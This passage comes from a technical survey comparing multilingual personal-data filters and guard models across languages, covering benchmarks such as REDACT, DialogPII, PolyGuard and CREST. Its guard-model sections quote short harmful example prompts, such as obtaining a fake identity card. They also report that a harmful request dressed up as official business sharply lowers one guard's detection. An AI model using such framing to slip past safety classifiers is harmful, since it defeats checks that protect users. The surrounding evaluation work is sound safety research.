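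The filter still did badly in Farsi and Ukrainian, although the sentences in these languages don't seem to be much harder than the English ones. Fetahu and colleagues trained XLM-R, the multilingual model that did well in the African studies, on MultiCoNER itself, and it scored 0.61 in both English and Farsi and 0.66 in Ukrainian. These scores include products, places and other items, but for one group of people, artists, XLM-R scored 0.72 in both English and Farsi and 0.69 in Ukrainian. The sentences evidently contained the information needed to find the names, but the filter didn't use it.

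### Token splitting

Uppala considered whether the filter does worse in languages whose words break into more tokens. A model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Most common English words have their own token, but words in languages that were rare in the data used to build that vocabulary are split into several. More tokens per word give the filter more chances to mislabel part of a name. Its 257-token window also covers fewer words, about 106 in Bengali compared with 184 in English.

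This was a reasonable guess. *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) summarises earlier research in which the number of tokens per word was a useful guide to a language's share of the training data. *The Token Tax* (2025) reports that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons, across ten models and five subjects, although only 24 were statistically significant. The paper notes that the effects of tokens per word and scarce training data are hard to separate, because models usually split words into more tokens in a language with little training data and also perform worse in it.

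On MultiCoNER, the number of tokens per word didn't predict where the filter failed. Bengali has the most tokens per word, yet it scored five times as high as Farsi, which has only slightly more than English. Hindi scored higher than Chinese despite having more tokens per word. Ukrainian fits the theory that more tokens per word lead to lower scores, but one language out of six is poor support. Six languages are also too few to rule out a smaller effect, which differences in training data and translation might hide.

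Uppala suggests that training data is the most likely remaining cause. This is plausible for Hausa, Farsi and Ukrainian, but outsiders can't check because OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown of its training data by language. It is a poor explanation for Italian, because the filter found 96% of the identifiers in the Italian text of PII-Masking-300k, so it can evidently handle the language, yet it scored 0.05 on Italian sentences from Wikipedia.

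### Public figures and private people

Many of the people named in MultiCoNER are athletes, politicians, artists and scientists with entries in Wikipedia or the related database Wikidata. OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to remove the names of private people and, as it emphasised in the announcement, to leave public information in place. If the filter leaves a famous footballer's name in a sentence about a cup final, it is working as designed, but the name counts as a miss on MultiCoNER.

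The filter's category for people covers only private people, so it may not match the names in the evaluation, though Uppala argues that it does because the evaluation used only people's names. The English results look much as they would if the filter ignored public figures. On MultiCoNER, its precision was 0.68 and its recall only 0.28. On a synthetic set of medical questions, where the identifiers belong to the person asking, its recall was 0.82. Short sentences without capitals could also have lowered recall on MultiCoNER. Researchers could separate the two causes by putting private people's names into the same sentences and running the filter again.

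MultiCoNER is therefore a poor measure of how many private names the filter misses, though it is somewhat better for comparing languages. A policy of ignoring public figures should lower the score in every language, and it doesn't obviously explain why Ukrainian scores so much lower than English. The policy might explain the gap if the filter treats nearly every name in some encyclopaedic styles as public. That would also account for the strange result in Italian, but nobody has tested this.

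When Uppala used invented customer-support messages instead, the gap between English and the other languages nearly disappeared. The filter's F1 was 0.60 in English, 0.60 in German, 0.61 in Dutch, 0.62 in French and 0.65 in Spanish, and only Danish was clearly lower, at 0.53. In English, it scored at least 0.92 on email addresses and phone numbers but 0.39 on names and 0.30 on addresses. Uppala doesn't give figures for names in the other languages.

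All six of those languages use Latin script. Uppala found no large dataset of personal data in Arabic or Cyrillic script, although Vats and colleagues have since tested the filter and four other detectors on personal data in 25 languages. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (Sadani and Kumar, 2026) provides limited evidence from 100 invented tax forms, payslips, bank statements and similar documents from the United States, India, Germany, Mexico, Japan and China. The filter's recall was 0.627, and a quarter of the identifiers remained in the text in full. Addresses in languages other than English were the largest source of misses, even though 61 of the 100 forms came from the United States or used Indian English. Sadani and Kumar don't say which languages were worst.

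### A hundred labelled examples

Uppala also investigated how many labelled examples a developer would need to beat the filter with a smaller model. The smaller model was the large version of XLM-R, which has about 550 million parameters to the filter's 1.5 billion. Uppala fine-tuned it on the customer-support messages in three languages and compared its F1 with that of the unmodified filter:

| Language | Privacy Filter | XLM-R, 100 examples | XLM-R, 500 examples | XLM-R, 1,000 examples |
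|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.620 | 0.756 | 0.870 | 0.876 |
| German | 0.601 | 0.828 | 0.886 | 0.893 |
| Spanish | 0.645 | 0.760 | 0.849 | 0.863 |

XLM-R overtook the filter in all three languages with 100 examples. In English, it needed about 500 on a general set of synthetic personal data and about 1,000 on the medical questions. Uppala didn't repeat the experiment on the English customer-support messages, so these results don't show that English needs more examples than French.

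The comparison was not quite fair to the filter, because Uppala used exact matching for the filter but counted any overlap with the correct span as a success for XLM-R. Graehl (2026) also points out the looser rule in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*.

Nobody has published the scores under a common scoring rule, but OpenAI's results suggest how much the choice of rule can matter. On PII-Masking-300k, the filter's F1 was 0.960 when OpenAI counted tokens and 0.926 when it counted exact spans. On a collection of passwords and keys in computer code, the figures were 0.842 and 0.617. XLM-R's lead of 12 points in Spanish after 100 examples could therefore come largely from the scoring. Its leads of 20 to 29 points after 500 examples are harder to explain that way.

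The filter also had no training on these messages. OpenAI designed it for fine-tuning. On a set of medical and legal questions, its F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.879 after training on 1% of the available examples, and to 0.962 after training on 10%. Uppala acknowledges that fine-tuning the filter might change the result. The experiment shows that some local training beats none, but not which model a developer should train.

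XLM-R also had a simpler task, because it only had to mark whether text was personal data, not which category it belonged to. When Uppala trained it to distinguish 17 categories using 100 English examples, its F1 fell from 0.634 to 0.360. A service that has to delete names but keep dates needs those categories, so it will need more examples than one that deletes all identifiers.

Graehl's newer comparison applies the same matching rule to every detector, counting a detection if it and the correct region each cover at least 80% of the other. On human-labelled text in English, German, Spanish, French, Portuguese, Arabic and Chinese, a version of XLM-R that Graehl had trained for the task scored 88.2 out of 100, while the best of five versions of Privacy Filter scored 37.0. Much of this difference may arise because the test included categories that the filter doesn't have. Graehl excused another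 detector, GLiNER2, from categories it lacks but didn't do the same for the filter. The XLM-R tagger also gained about ten points from learning the human annotators' conventions, an advantage the filter didn't have.

The best version of the filter in that test came from OpenMed, a group that publishes open medical models, which had fine-tuned it on several languages to narrow the language gap. An earlier OpenMed version covers 16 languages, including Arabic, Bengali and Telugu, and is described on its Hugging Face page, *privacy-filter-multilingual*, as "Multilingual but uneven". It works best in languages with plenty of labelled personal data, such as German, Spanish and Hindi, and its main weakness remains Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Its training texts were all synthetic, so it may do less well on real messages, even in its stronger languages.

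Labels for more languages needn't cost much. Graehl used language models to mark personal data in ordinary web text in 35 languages, and estimates that labelling the last 50,000 or so training texts would cost about $53 at current prices. The labels include any mistakes the models make with unfamiliar names, and Graehl could compare the tagger trained on them with human judgement in only seven of the 35 languages.

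## REDACT: a test of personal-data detectors in 25 languages

OpenAI, Uppala and Graehl tested Privacy Filter on different texts and with different scoring rules, so their figures are hard to compare. In June 2026, researchers at the business software company ServiceNow published the REDACT benchmark and used it to test five detectors on the same documents in 25 languages. It has 13,427 short documents, or records, with labels on 324,078 pieces of personal data. A language model wrote all the records, so they contain no real person's details.

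### How ServiceNow built the records

Vats and colleagues started with 51 types of personal data, from names and passport numbers to religion and allergies. For each type and language, four people, with help from Claude Opus 4.6, listed the forms it can take, and the researchers kept every form that anyone listed. The resulting catalogue of 4,127 patterns includes national identity numbers with valid check digits and dates of birth in seven calendars besides the Gregorian one.

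The researchers also wanted to vary nine conditions, including the language, the subject, the format, the length and the amount of code-mixing. These have 10,886,400 possible combinations, far too many to write out. They therefore used a covering array, a plan in which every value of one condition appears at least once with every value of each other condition. With only three conditions of two values each, four records are enough instead of eight:

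| Record | Language | Format | Code-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thai | Email | None |
| 2 | Thai | Log entry | Heavy |
| 3 | Hindi | Email | Heavy |
| 4 | Hindi | Log entry | None |

Thai and Hindi each appear with both formats and both levels of mixing. But no record is a Thai email with heavy mixing, so a detector that failed only on that combination would pass. The full benchmark covers 98.2% of all pairs. The rest are missing because the researchers removed some planned records that were faulty.

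For each record, a language model received the planned conditions, 16 rules and ten worked examples. It returned a text and a list of the personal data in it. A program then located each item in the text, and GPT-4o mini repaired the records that failed this check. Only about half of the patterns in the catalogue appeared in the finished texts.

The labels seem mostly good. Two people checked 510 of them and agreed with the type 99.1% of the time, and an audit of 25 complete records found that fewer than 3.3% of items lacked a label. However, 510 labels is only about 20 per language, and Vats and colleagues don't say which of the languages the two checkers could read.

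### Five detectors on the same 1,000 records

Running large language models on the whole benchmark would have been expensive, so the researchers used 1,000 records, 40 in each language. The detectors were Microsoft's Presidio; GLiNER, a small tagger that looks for whatever types the user lists; Privacy Filter; and two general-purpose language models. These are their F1 scores:

| Detector | Any overlap | Exact span | Any overlap, all 51 types weighted equally |
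|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 | 0.063 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 | 0.224 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 | 0.565 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 | 0.619 |

Privacy Filter has only eight categories, so it does much worse when rare types count as much as common ones. Its score also falls by two-thirds under exact matching, to below GLiNER's. It may be marking a whole address where the benchmark labels the street and the city separately, which would do no harm in a redacted document.

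The ranking of the detectors depends heavily on the test. On Graehl's human-labelled texts, Presidio scored 61.4 out of 100, well ahead of every version of Privacy Filter. Those texts include many organisations and places, which OpenAI didn't design its filter to mark. Graehl also didn't penalise detectors for choosing the wrong type, whereas REDACT requires the right one of 51 types.

The language models may have had an advantage on REDACT because a language model wrote the texts. A model presumably generates names that it would also detect as names, so the benchmark probably contains few names like Albanir or Adomite. Newer models than these two may well score higher, but the same doubt would apply to their scores.

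In all 25 languages, the two language models scored highest and Presidio lowest. GLiNER and Privacy Filter had similar scores, and their order varied in a few languages. A company that works in several of these languages can therefore expect roughly the same ranking in each. But its users may not be equally protected, because even the best detector for a language may miss a lot of personal data.

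With 40 records per language, only large differences between languages would mean much. Suppose that a detector's recall varies from record to record with a standard deviation of 0.20. The margin of error for one language is then:

1.96 × 0.20 / √40 = 0.06

The margin of error for the difference between two languages is about 0.09, so recall of 0.60 in one and 0.53 in the other could differ by chance. The records also aren't translations of one another, so one language may have harder texts. To address this, Vats and colleagues built a mode that keeps the same personal data and changes a single condition, but they have left the experiment that uses it for later.

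### Religion, health and "J. Smith"

Vats and colleagues gave every item a sensitivity level. The highest level covers religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation, political party, union membership, crime, health and dates of birth. European data protection law treats most of these as special categories. Presidio's recall was 0.07 at this level and 0.23 at the lowest, which includes cities and job titles. Presidio relies largely on written patterns, and words such as "Catholic" have no fixed format for a pattern to match.

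The other four detectors did better on the most sensitive data than on the rest, with recall of 0.42 for GLiNER, 0.57 for Privacy Filter, 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude. Privacy Filter's figure is misleading because, according to Vats and colleagues, much of it comes from broad labels for identity and account numbers, and the detector still has difficulty with religion, for which it has no category.

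The language models' results may also be inflated, because machine-written records tend to state details such as religion openly, as in "Religion: Hindu", while someone writing to a chatbot is more likely to mention fasting or a Friday sermon. The two human checkers also often disagreed about an item's sensitivity level. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Presidio caught 23% of complete items but only 2% of partial ones, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of an identity number. GPT-4.1 caught 78% of the partial items and Claude 84%. Partial items matter because "J. Smith" next to an employer and a town may be enough to identify someone.

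Presidio's recall of 0.07 on obscured items is harder to interpret. Some are masks like "[NAME]", which reveal nothing, so missing one does no harm. Others are names that a scanner has garbled, perhaps with a zero in place of an "o", but that a human reader could still work out. A privacy test should score the two kinds separately.

### Splitting a name into parts

Before releasing REDACT, Vats and colleagues ran six quality checks on it, and it failed one. The language model that wrote the records was supposed to label each full name and also label the given name and family name within it. It usually did this for names made of a given name and a surname, but did worse with patronymics, compound surnames and names whose parts can't be told apart by position.

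Take the Russian name Anna Sergeevna Petrova. Anna is her given name, Petrova is her family name, and Sergeevna means that her father is called Sergei. Here is how the labels should look in three common forms of the name, next to the result of a simple rule that takes the first word as the given name and the last as the family name:

| Form | Given name | Family name | Result of the simple rule |
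|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Sergeevna Petrova | Anna | Petrova | Anna / Petrova |
| Petrova Anna Sergeevna (official lists) | Anna | Petrova | Petrova / Sergeevna |
| Anna Sergeevna (polite address) | Anna | None | Anna / Sergeevna |

The rule works only for the form that resembles an English name. Even there, the patronymic Sergeevna fits neither label, so an annotator has to leave it out or attach it to one of the other names. The instructions for REDACT list Russian patronymics, Hungarian word order and Spanish double surnames as cases to handle, but the model still made mistakes. In the Spanish name María José Carreño Quiñones, the rule would mark María and Quiñones but miss José and Carreño.

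These mistakes also affect the scores. If the benchmark labels Petrova as the given name and Sergeevna as the family name, a detector that splits the name correctly gets two misses and two false alarms, even when any overlap counts as a match. All five detectors scored poorly on parts of names, probably partly because of their own weakness and partly because of labeling errors. The published scores don't separate the two.

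So the benchmark and the filters it is meant to test both have trouble with some of the same names, and the benchmark's scores for parts of names are least reliable where a service most needs them. The problem is limited, because a program can remove "Anna Sergeevna Petrova" in full without identifying each part of the name. It has to identify the parts if it must find "Anna Sergeevna" later in the document or replace her name with an invented one that reads naturally. Vats and colleagues say better splitting of names is a priority for their next version.

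Graehl's tagger can also label parts of names, but Graehl had no independent human labels to check them against. Chinese and Japanese add another difficulty, since one token may contain the end of the family name and the start of the given name. Graehl also leaves open whether the tagger can find a name that is unusual for the language around it, and suggests testing this by putting names from other countries into the same sentences. Xiao and colleagues' study of hospital notes used much the same method, but only in English.

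### Languages that REDACT leaves out

The 25 languages include two varieties each of French, Portuguese and Chinese, so there are 22 distinct languages, 14 of them European. Vats and colleagues class 16 of the 25 as lower-resource, which must include at least seven European ones. Swedish and Czech have far more labelled data than Hausa or Wolof, even if they have less than English.

REDACT has no language from sub-Saharan Africa, so it can't show whether other detectors share Privacy Filter's weakness in Hausa. It also lacks Bengali, Urdu and Indonesian, which have hundreds of millions of speakers between them. Graehl's training data includes all three, but the human-labelled test texts don't. Indonesian, Malay and Tamil, all missing from REDACT, are major languages of the regions where many people have a single name. REDACT also lacks Vietnamese, so it can't test detectors on documents that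 call Nguyễn Tấn Dũng "Mr. Dũng".

### The same conversations in eleven languages

*DialogPII* (Roller, Czehmann and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from June 2026, compares languages more clearly because its texts have much the same content in each. It uses 147 invented conversations, including emergency calls, therapy sessions and police reports. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of them in English and translated them into ten other languages, replacing the names, streets and institutions with local ones. People then corrected the results.

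The researchers trained one tagger on all eleven languages together and tested it on conversations they had held back. These are the F1 scores when any overlap counts and the type doesn't matter:

| Language | F1 |
|---|---|
| English | 95.1 |
| German | 94.1 |
| Spanish | 93.8 |
| Finnish | 92.6 |
| Polish | 92.3 |
| Portuguese | 92.2 |
| Italian | 91.6 |
| French | 91.3 |
| Turkish | 90.0 |
| Hindi | 88.1 |
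| Arabic | 82.9 |

The tagger scored 12 points lower in Arabic than in English, even though it learned from nearly the same amount of labelled text in both. Roller and colleagues suggest script, word structure and the smaller resources available for Arabic and Hindi as reasons. Labelling errors could be another, since reviewers found that the labels sometimes followed English word boundaries too closely in Finnish, Polish and Arabic. But the tagger scored above 92 in Finnish and Polish, so that problem alone is unlikely to explain the Arabic result.

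The scores are probably too high in every language. Reviewers rated the variety of names 3.5 out of 5, the lowest rating for any aspect of the data, because the same surnames, hospitals and districts recurred. A tagger can score well on such a test by memorizing names from its training data. Reviewers also found addresses and greetings in non-English text that followed English conventions, which would make those languages look easier than they are for a tagger trained mainly on English.

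Roller and colleagues then tried the tagger on ten real phone calls between friends and relatives, five in English and five in German. By the same measure, its score fell from 95.1 to 85.0 in English and from 94.1 to 85.8 in German. When the tagger also had to get the type right, its English score fell from above 90 to 71.9. The drop in English from invented to real conversations was almost as large as the gap between English and Arabic. Ten calls is a small sample, and the researchers didn't test real calls in Arabic or Hindi, where the drop could be larger.

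REDACT may overstate protection in the same way. Vats and colleagues haven't yet shown that detectors rank in the same order on REDACT's records as on real documents. To show this, they would need public collections of real personal data, which are mostly in English and cover few types of data.

### Adding patterns for each country

One possible remedy is to combine a language model with patterns written for each country. Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection*, built such a system, called RECAP, for 13 combinations of language and country. It needs no training and works in three phases:

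1. Written patterns find data with a fixed format, such as India's Aadhaar identity number or a Belgian social security number. GPT-4o separately looks for names, addresses, usernames and passwords.
2. One number often matches several patterns. GPT-4o reads the surrounding text and chooses the likeliest label.
3. A program removes overlapping labels, such as an age of "24" inside "24 Lincoln Avenue". GPT-4o then checks whether the short numbers that remain, such as ages and card security codes, make sense in context.

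The researchers tested RECAP on about 1,500 expert-written texts containing invented personal data. Its F1 was 0.511 after the first phase, 0.585 after the second and 0.657 after the third. GPT-4o alone scored 0.558, so adding the patterns lowered the score until the later phases resolved the conflicts. A developer who simply runs a list of patterns alongside a language model may therefore gain nothing.

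Recall rose from 0.437 for GPT-4o alone to 0.605 for RECAP, while precision fell from 0.795 to 0.729. That is usually a good exchange for a privacy filter. But the gain varied a lot between countries, as these recall figures show:

| Language and country | GPT-4o alone | RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.247 | 0.555 |
| Vietnamese, Vietnam | 0.354 | 0.453 |
| Dutch, Netherlands | 0.358 | 0.517 |
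| Swedish, Sweden | 0.397 | 0.692 |
| Arabic, United Arab Emirates | 0.442 | 0.537 |
| Dutch, Belgium | 0.487 | 0.786 |
| Hindi, India | 0.534 | 0.628 |
| Chinese, Singapore | 0.603 | 0.762 |

RECAP protects people better in all 13 places, including the five not listed here, but hardly more equally. The gap between the highest and lowest recall only shrank from 0.36 to 0.33. The two Dutch results show that language isn't the only cause of the differences. RECAP found 79% of the personal data in Belgian texts and 52% in those from the Netherlands, perhaps because the texts contained different kinds of data. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 45 Belgian texts.

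Rajgarhia and colleagues also compared RECAP with ordinary taggers, which averaged 0.360, but the comparison is rather unfair because RECAP covers more than 300 types of data, while the taggers detect only general types such as people, places and organisations. In Vietnamese, the tagger scored higher than RECAP, at 0.694 against 0.571, but its test had 242 items to find, compared with 2,250 in RECAP's.

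RECAP relies entirely on GPT-4o to detect names, so someone called Adomite, or a Russian whose colleagues call her Anna Sergeevna, would get only the protection that model provides. RECAP's patterns are most useful for identity numbers, tax codes and phone numbers, whose formats governments and phone companies publish. A developer could write these patterns for Nigeria or Bangladesh without any labelled sentences in Hausa or Bengali.

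## Guard models trained for many languages

Guard models have to judge the purpose of a whole text, whereas privacy filters look for a few words in it. Early guard models learned to do this mostly from English examples. In 2025, three teams tried to extend guard models to more languages. One translated the English training data, another adapted the examples to other cultures before translating them, and the third trained on a few languages chosen to represent the rest. Their models did far better outside English than earlier guard models. It is harder to tell how close they came to equal protection, because many of the test sets consist of translated prompts and some contain no harmless prompts.

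### What an English guard model carries into other languages

To train a guard model, developers first collect prompts and answers and label each one. NVIDIA's English collection, Aegis 2.0, has about 30,000 training examples that people labelled as safe or unsafe, with 12 main categories of hazard. The developers then show each example to a language model and calculate a penalty from the probability it gives to the correct label:

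penalty = −ln(probability of the correct label)

If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.2 for an unsafe prompt, the penalty is 1.61, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training changes the model's weights slightly to lower the penalty, then moves on to the next example.

Training on English examples also helps the model somewhat in other languages, through the same cross-lingual transfer used by the taggers in the African studies. But transfer is weaker for languages that were rare in pretraining, and probably for slang and insults.

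Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, measured how much of the skill carries over. They tested several guards on RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that people translated by hand into many languages. These are the F1 scores for an English-only guard from NVIDIA, for Meta's Llama Guard 3, and for two of the new multilingual guards:

| Language | English-only NVIDIA guard | Llama Guard 3 | PolyGuard | Nemotron Safety Guard v3 |
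|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.973 | 0.495 | 0.916 | 0.962 |
| Chinese | 0.775 | 0.458 | 0.913 | 0.944 |
| French | 0.795 | 0.490 | 0.904 | 0.933 |
| Japanese | 0.584 | 0.463 | 0.895 | 0.925 |
| German | 0.747 | 0.504 | 0.904 | 0.923 |
| Spanish | 0.831 | 0.492 | 0.897 | 0.916 |
| Hindi | 0.594 | 0.520 | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Arabic | 0.245 | 0.442 | 0.828 | 0.889 |
| Thai | 0.436 | 0.368 | 0.767 | 0.840 |

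The English-only guard was the best of the four in English but nearly useless in Arabic. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports the same weakness in WildGuard, another English-first guard, which scored 0.94 in English and 0.17 in Arabic. Llama Guard 3, which supports eight languages, was more even but did badly in all of them, partly because its categories cover dangerous requests better than insults.

Both multilingual guards, Nemotron Safety Guard v3 and PolyGuard, narrowed the gap between English and other languages considerably. The gap between English and Arabic was 73 points for NVIDIA's English-only guard and 7 for Nemotron, which has the same base model. But Thai was still 12 points behind English for Nemotron and 15 for PolyGuard, although both were trained on Thai.

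### PolyGuard and translated training data

Kumar and colleagues built PolyGuard from WildGuardMix, an English collection of prompts and answers:

1. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o assigned hazard categories to each English example, and a larger Llama model settled their disagreements.
2. Two open translation models put the examples into 16 other languages. Each translation kept the label of its English original.
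3. The researchers added about 430,000 examples from real conversations with chatbots in many languages, which GPT-4o labelled. This brought the total to 1.91 million.
4. They fine-tuned three base models, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B.

They also had GPT-4o translate WildGuardMix's test examples to make PolyGuardPrompts, a test set of 29,000 items. The Qwen 7B version of PolyGuard had an F1 of 0.871 for detecting the set's harmful prompts across the 17 languages, compared with 0.680 for Llama Guard 3. Joshi and colleagues tested the same version in nine of the languages and found scores from 0.830 in Hindi to 0.875 in English. The English-only NVIDIA guard scored 0.827 in English but 0.418 in Japanese.

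PolyGuard has an advantage on this test because its training examples and the test examples come from the same English collection. The real conversations were meant to make the guard more robust, and they did help on a test of real chats. But across four outside test sets, they raised the Qwen version's average F1 only from 0.746 to 0.749.

Another weakness is that people often disagree about which texts should be labelled harmful. Kumar and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 50 texts per language. The judges' agreement on harmfulness, corrected for chance, was 0.46, where 1 is perfect, and it was no better for the English originals than for the translations. If people disagree this often, a guard's score partly measures whether it shares the labellers' opinions.

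The majority verdicts on the original and the translation nearly always matched, with agreement of 0.94. That suggests translation rarely changes whether a text is harmful, although the same people judged both versions and may have wanted to be consistent. Agreement was lowest for Japanese, at 0.76.

Poor translations in the training data also did less damage than one might expect. Removing them improved the Ministral version on most tests but made the Qwen version worse. But PolyGuard leaves out low-resource languages because Kumar and colleagues had no good enough models for them.

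### Nemotron Safety Guard v3 and cultural adaptation

An accurate translation can still be a poor training example. Aegis 2.0 contains the question "How can I get a fake Social Security card to get a job?" Translated into Hindi, it is still about an American document that few people in India would want to forge, so a guard model trained on it learns little about the identity fraud it might encounter there. Joshi and colleagues suggest changing the question to "How can I get a fake Aadhaar card to get a SIM?", which replaces both the document and the motive but keeps the request equally harmful.

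They automated this kind of change in four steps:

1. A language model sorts the English examples into general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house, and those tied to a culture. About a quarter are tied to a culture.
2. A second model rewrites the culture-specific examples for each target culture, still in English. A jury of models then labels the new version, and the example stays only if the majority label matches the original one.
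3. Google Translate puts everything into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. The researchers chose it partly because, unlike language models, it doesn't refuse to translate harmful text.
4. A program translates each example back into English and discards it if NVIDIA's English guard now labels it differently. "How do I pick a lock?" might come back from Hindi as "How do I open the lock?", which is harmless. Another model removes the worst translations.

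The dataset has 386,661 examples in nine languages, including some invented adversarial prompts. NVIDIA used about 339,000 of the examples to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B. The resulting guard averaged 0.842 over eight sets of prompts and answers, slightly ahead of PolyGuard's 0.831. PolyGuard was still better at classifying prompts on its own test, scoring 0.847 to the NVIDIA guard's 0.793.

Cultural adaptation seems to have contributed little to this. A version of the guard that used translation without adaptation averaged 0.817, and adaptation raised the average to 0.828. The largest gain was on the prompts in PolyGuardPrompts, from 0.749 to 0.789, but the English score rose almost as much, from 0.811 to 0.848. Better knowledge of Indian or Thai culture can't explain an improvement in English. On RTP-LX, the average fell slightly.

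The best evidence for adaptation comes from the culture-specific prompts in NVIDIA's own test, where F1 rose from 0.933 to 0.955 in Hindi and from 0.914 to 0.948 in Thai. Yet PolyGuard, which had no cultural adaptation, averaged 0.951 on these prompts, as good as NVIDIA's finished guard. The test may favour PolyGuard because it was part of the jury that approved the adapted examples. NVIDIA's guard was clearly better on answers to culture-specific prompts, scoring 0.935 against PolyGuard's 0.857.

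The method also has limits that more data wouldn't remove. It starts from American examples and a fixed list of hazards, so it can replace a Social Security card but can't add a kind of harm missing from the list. The rewriting happens in English, which leaves out insults that work only in Thai or Arabic. The fourth step may remove useful examples, because a local expression that Google Translate can't translate back into English will look like a mistake.

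### CREST and groups of similar languages

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to cover 100 languages with training data in only 13. They work for Repello AI, a company that sells AI security. Their method has four steps:

1. Translate the same set of prompts into all 100 languages and run them through XLM-R, the multilingual model used in several of the name studies. XLM-R turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the average over all the sentences gives a position for each language.
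2. Sort the languages into eight groups by how close their positions are.
3. Choose one or two languages with plenty of data from each group. Swahili represents a group with Hausa, Xhosa, Somali and Amharic, while Hindi and Tamil represent one with Bengali, Urdu and Sinhala.
4. Translate the Aegis 2.0 training data into the chosen languages and fine-tune XLM-R to label prompts as safe or unsafe.

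The groups don't follow language families or scripts exactly. Georgian is in the same group as Arabic, and Amharic, which has its own script, is in the same group as Swahili.

The larger version of CREST has about 560 million parameters, compared with PolyGuard's 7 billion. In five European languages, it scored two or three points higher than Llama Guard 3 and about the same as the smallest PolyGuard. In 11 low-resource languages that most guards don't cover and CREST wasn't trained on, its average F1 over six translated test sets was between 0.826 and 0.863, which looks close to its English score of 0.863.

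But four of the six test sets contain only harmful prompts. Precision is always perfect on such a test, because there is nothing harmless to flag, and F1 depends on recall alone:

F1 = 2 × recall / (1 + recall)

A guard that flagged every prompt would score 1. The other two test sets also contain harmless prompts, and averaging the two kinds of test separately gives a different result:

| Language | Four tests with only harmful prompts | Two tests that include harmless prompts |
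|---|---|---|
| English | 0.887 | 0.817 |
| Galician | 0.887 | 0.808 |
| Javanese | 0.902 | 0.785 |
| Georgian | 0.884 | 0.784 |
| Icelandic | 0.859 | 0.762 |
| Hausa | 0.884 | 0.749 |
| Thai | 0.900 | 0.742 |

CREST scored as well in Hausa and Thai as in English on tests with only harmful prompts, but on tests that also included harmless prompts, its F1 score was about seven points lower than in English. The most likely explanation is that it flags more harmless prompts in Hausa and Thai. This is an inference from the F1 scores, because Bansal and Mishra don't report false positive rates.

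The grouping itself helped somewhat. In Indian languages, a version trained only on Hindi averaged 0.863, and one trained only on Chinese averaged 0.827. But in East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese version was less than a point better than the Hindi one. Bansal and Mishra didn't compare their 13 languages with 13 chosen another way, so it isn't clear that the groups matter more than having a varied selection.

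Training on a language's own data made hardly any difference. On Sindhi tests, a guard trained on Sindhi scored 0.856 and the one trained on Hindi scored 0.861. The Sindhi training data and tests were both machine-translated, though, and text originally written in Sindhi might have produced a larger difference.

CREST did much worse on a set of questions about particular cultures, described as naturally collected. All the questions count as harmful, so the formula above gives the recall. The larger CREST model caught about 40% of them and PolyGuard about 61%. On IndicSafe, a set of prompts with local safety labels for India and its neighbours, CREST scored 0.818 on the originals and 0.849 on an English translation. This three-point gap is more reassuring, especially as some of the IndicSafe prompts are harmless.

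### Untranslated tests and untrained languages

The gap sometimes stays closed on prompts that people wrote in each language, so translated tests can't be the only reason it appears to have closed. The Aya red-teaming set contains harmful prompts collected in several languages, covering both global and local harms. NVIDIA's English-only guard caught 81% of the English prompts and 28% of the Arabic ones. Nemotron Safety Guard v3 caught 90% of the English and 94% of the Arabic, and PolyGuard caught 91% and 88%. This is good evidence that the new guards recognise harm in Arabic, but the set has no harmless prompts, so it can't be used to measure how often they raise false alarms.

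*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generated harmful and harmless prompts directly in 12 languages, based on local rules. PolyGuard's F1 was 0.89 on PolyGuardPrompts, 0.71 on the simpler BabelSafe prompts and 0.34 on BabelSafe prompts that presented a harmful request as official business. Language is probably not the main reason for the drop, since English is one of the 12 languages and the rules differ from those PolyGuard had learned.

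Test results can also exaggerate the gap. On XSafety, another multilingual set, Joshi and colleagues report that Nemotron Safety Guard v3 caught 81% of harmful prompts in English but only 47% to 50% in six other languages. The guard's F1 and recall together show that the test counted every non-English prompt as harmful but some English prompts as safe. XSafety contains innocent prompts, so the test apparently penalised the guard for passing them in every language except English.

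The same guard can get very different scores on the same test. For Qwen3Guard 8B on RTP-LX, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.79 and *SingGuard* (2026) reports 0.52. The researchers may have chosen different languages or used different thresholds for counting a prompt as toxic. A gap of a few points between two languages therefore means little unless both figures come from the same study.

Averages also hide weak languages. Qwen3Guard covers 119 languages, and its data relies heavily on machine translation from English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives separate RTP-LX results for the larger languages but combines 30 others into one average. In OpenGuardrails' results for the 4B version, F1 was about 0.92 in English, 0.84 for the combined group and 0.75 in Indonesian, which is reported separately. A language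 in the combined group could easily score as low as Indonesian without readers noticing.

Joshi and colleagues say their guard generalises well to languages outside its training data. As evidence, they give an average over 17 languages, nine of which were in the training data. The average was 0.850 on their own test prompts. If the model in this experiment was the released guard, which averaged 0.852 in its nine training languages, the average for the other eight is:

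(17 × 0.8495 − 9 × 0.8515) / 8 = 0.847

That is almost no loss, but the eight languages (Italian, Korean, Dutch, Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese) all have plenty of text for a base model to learn from.

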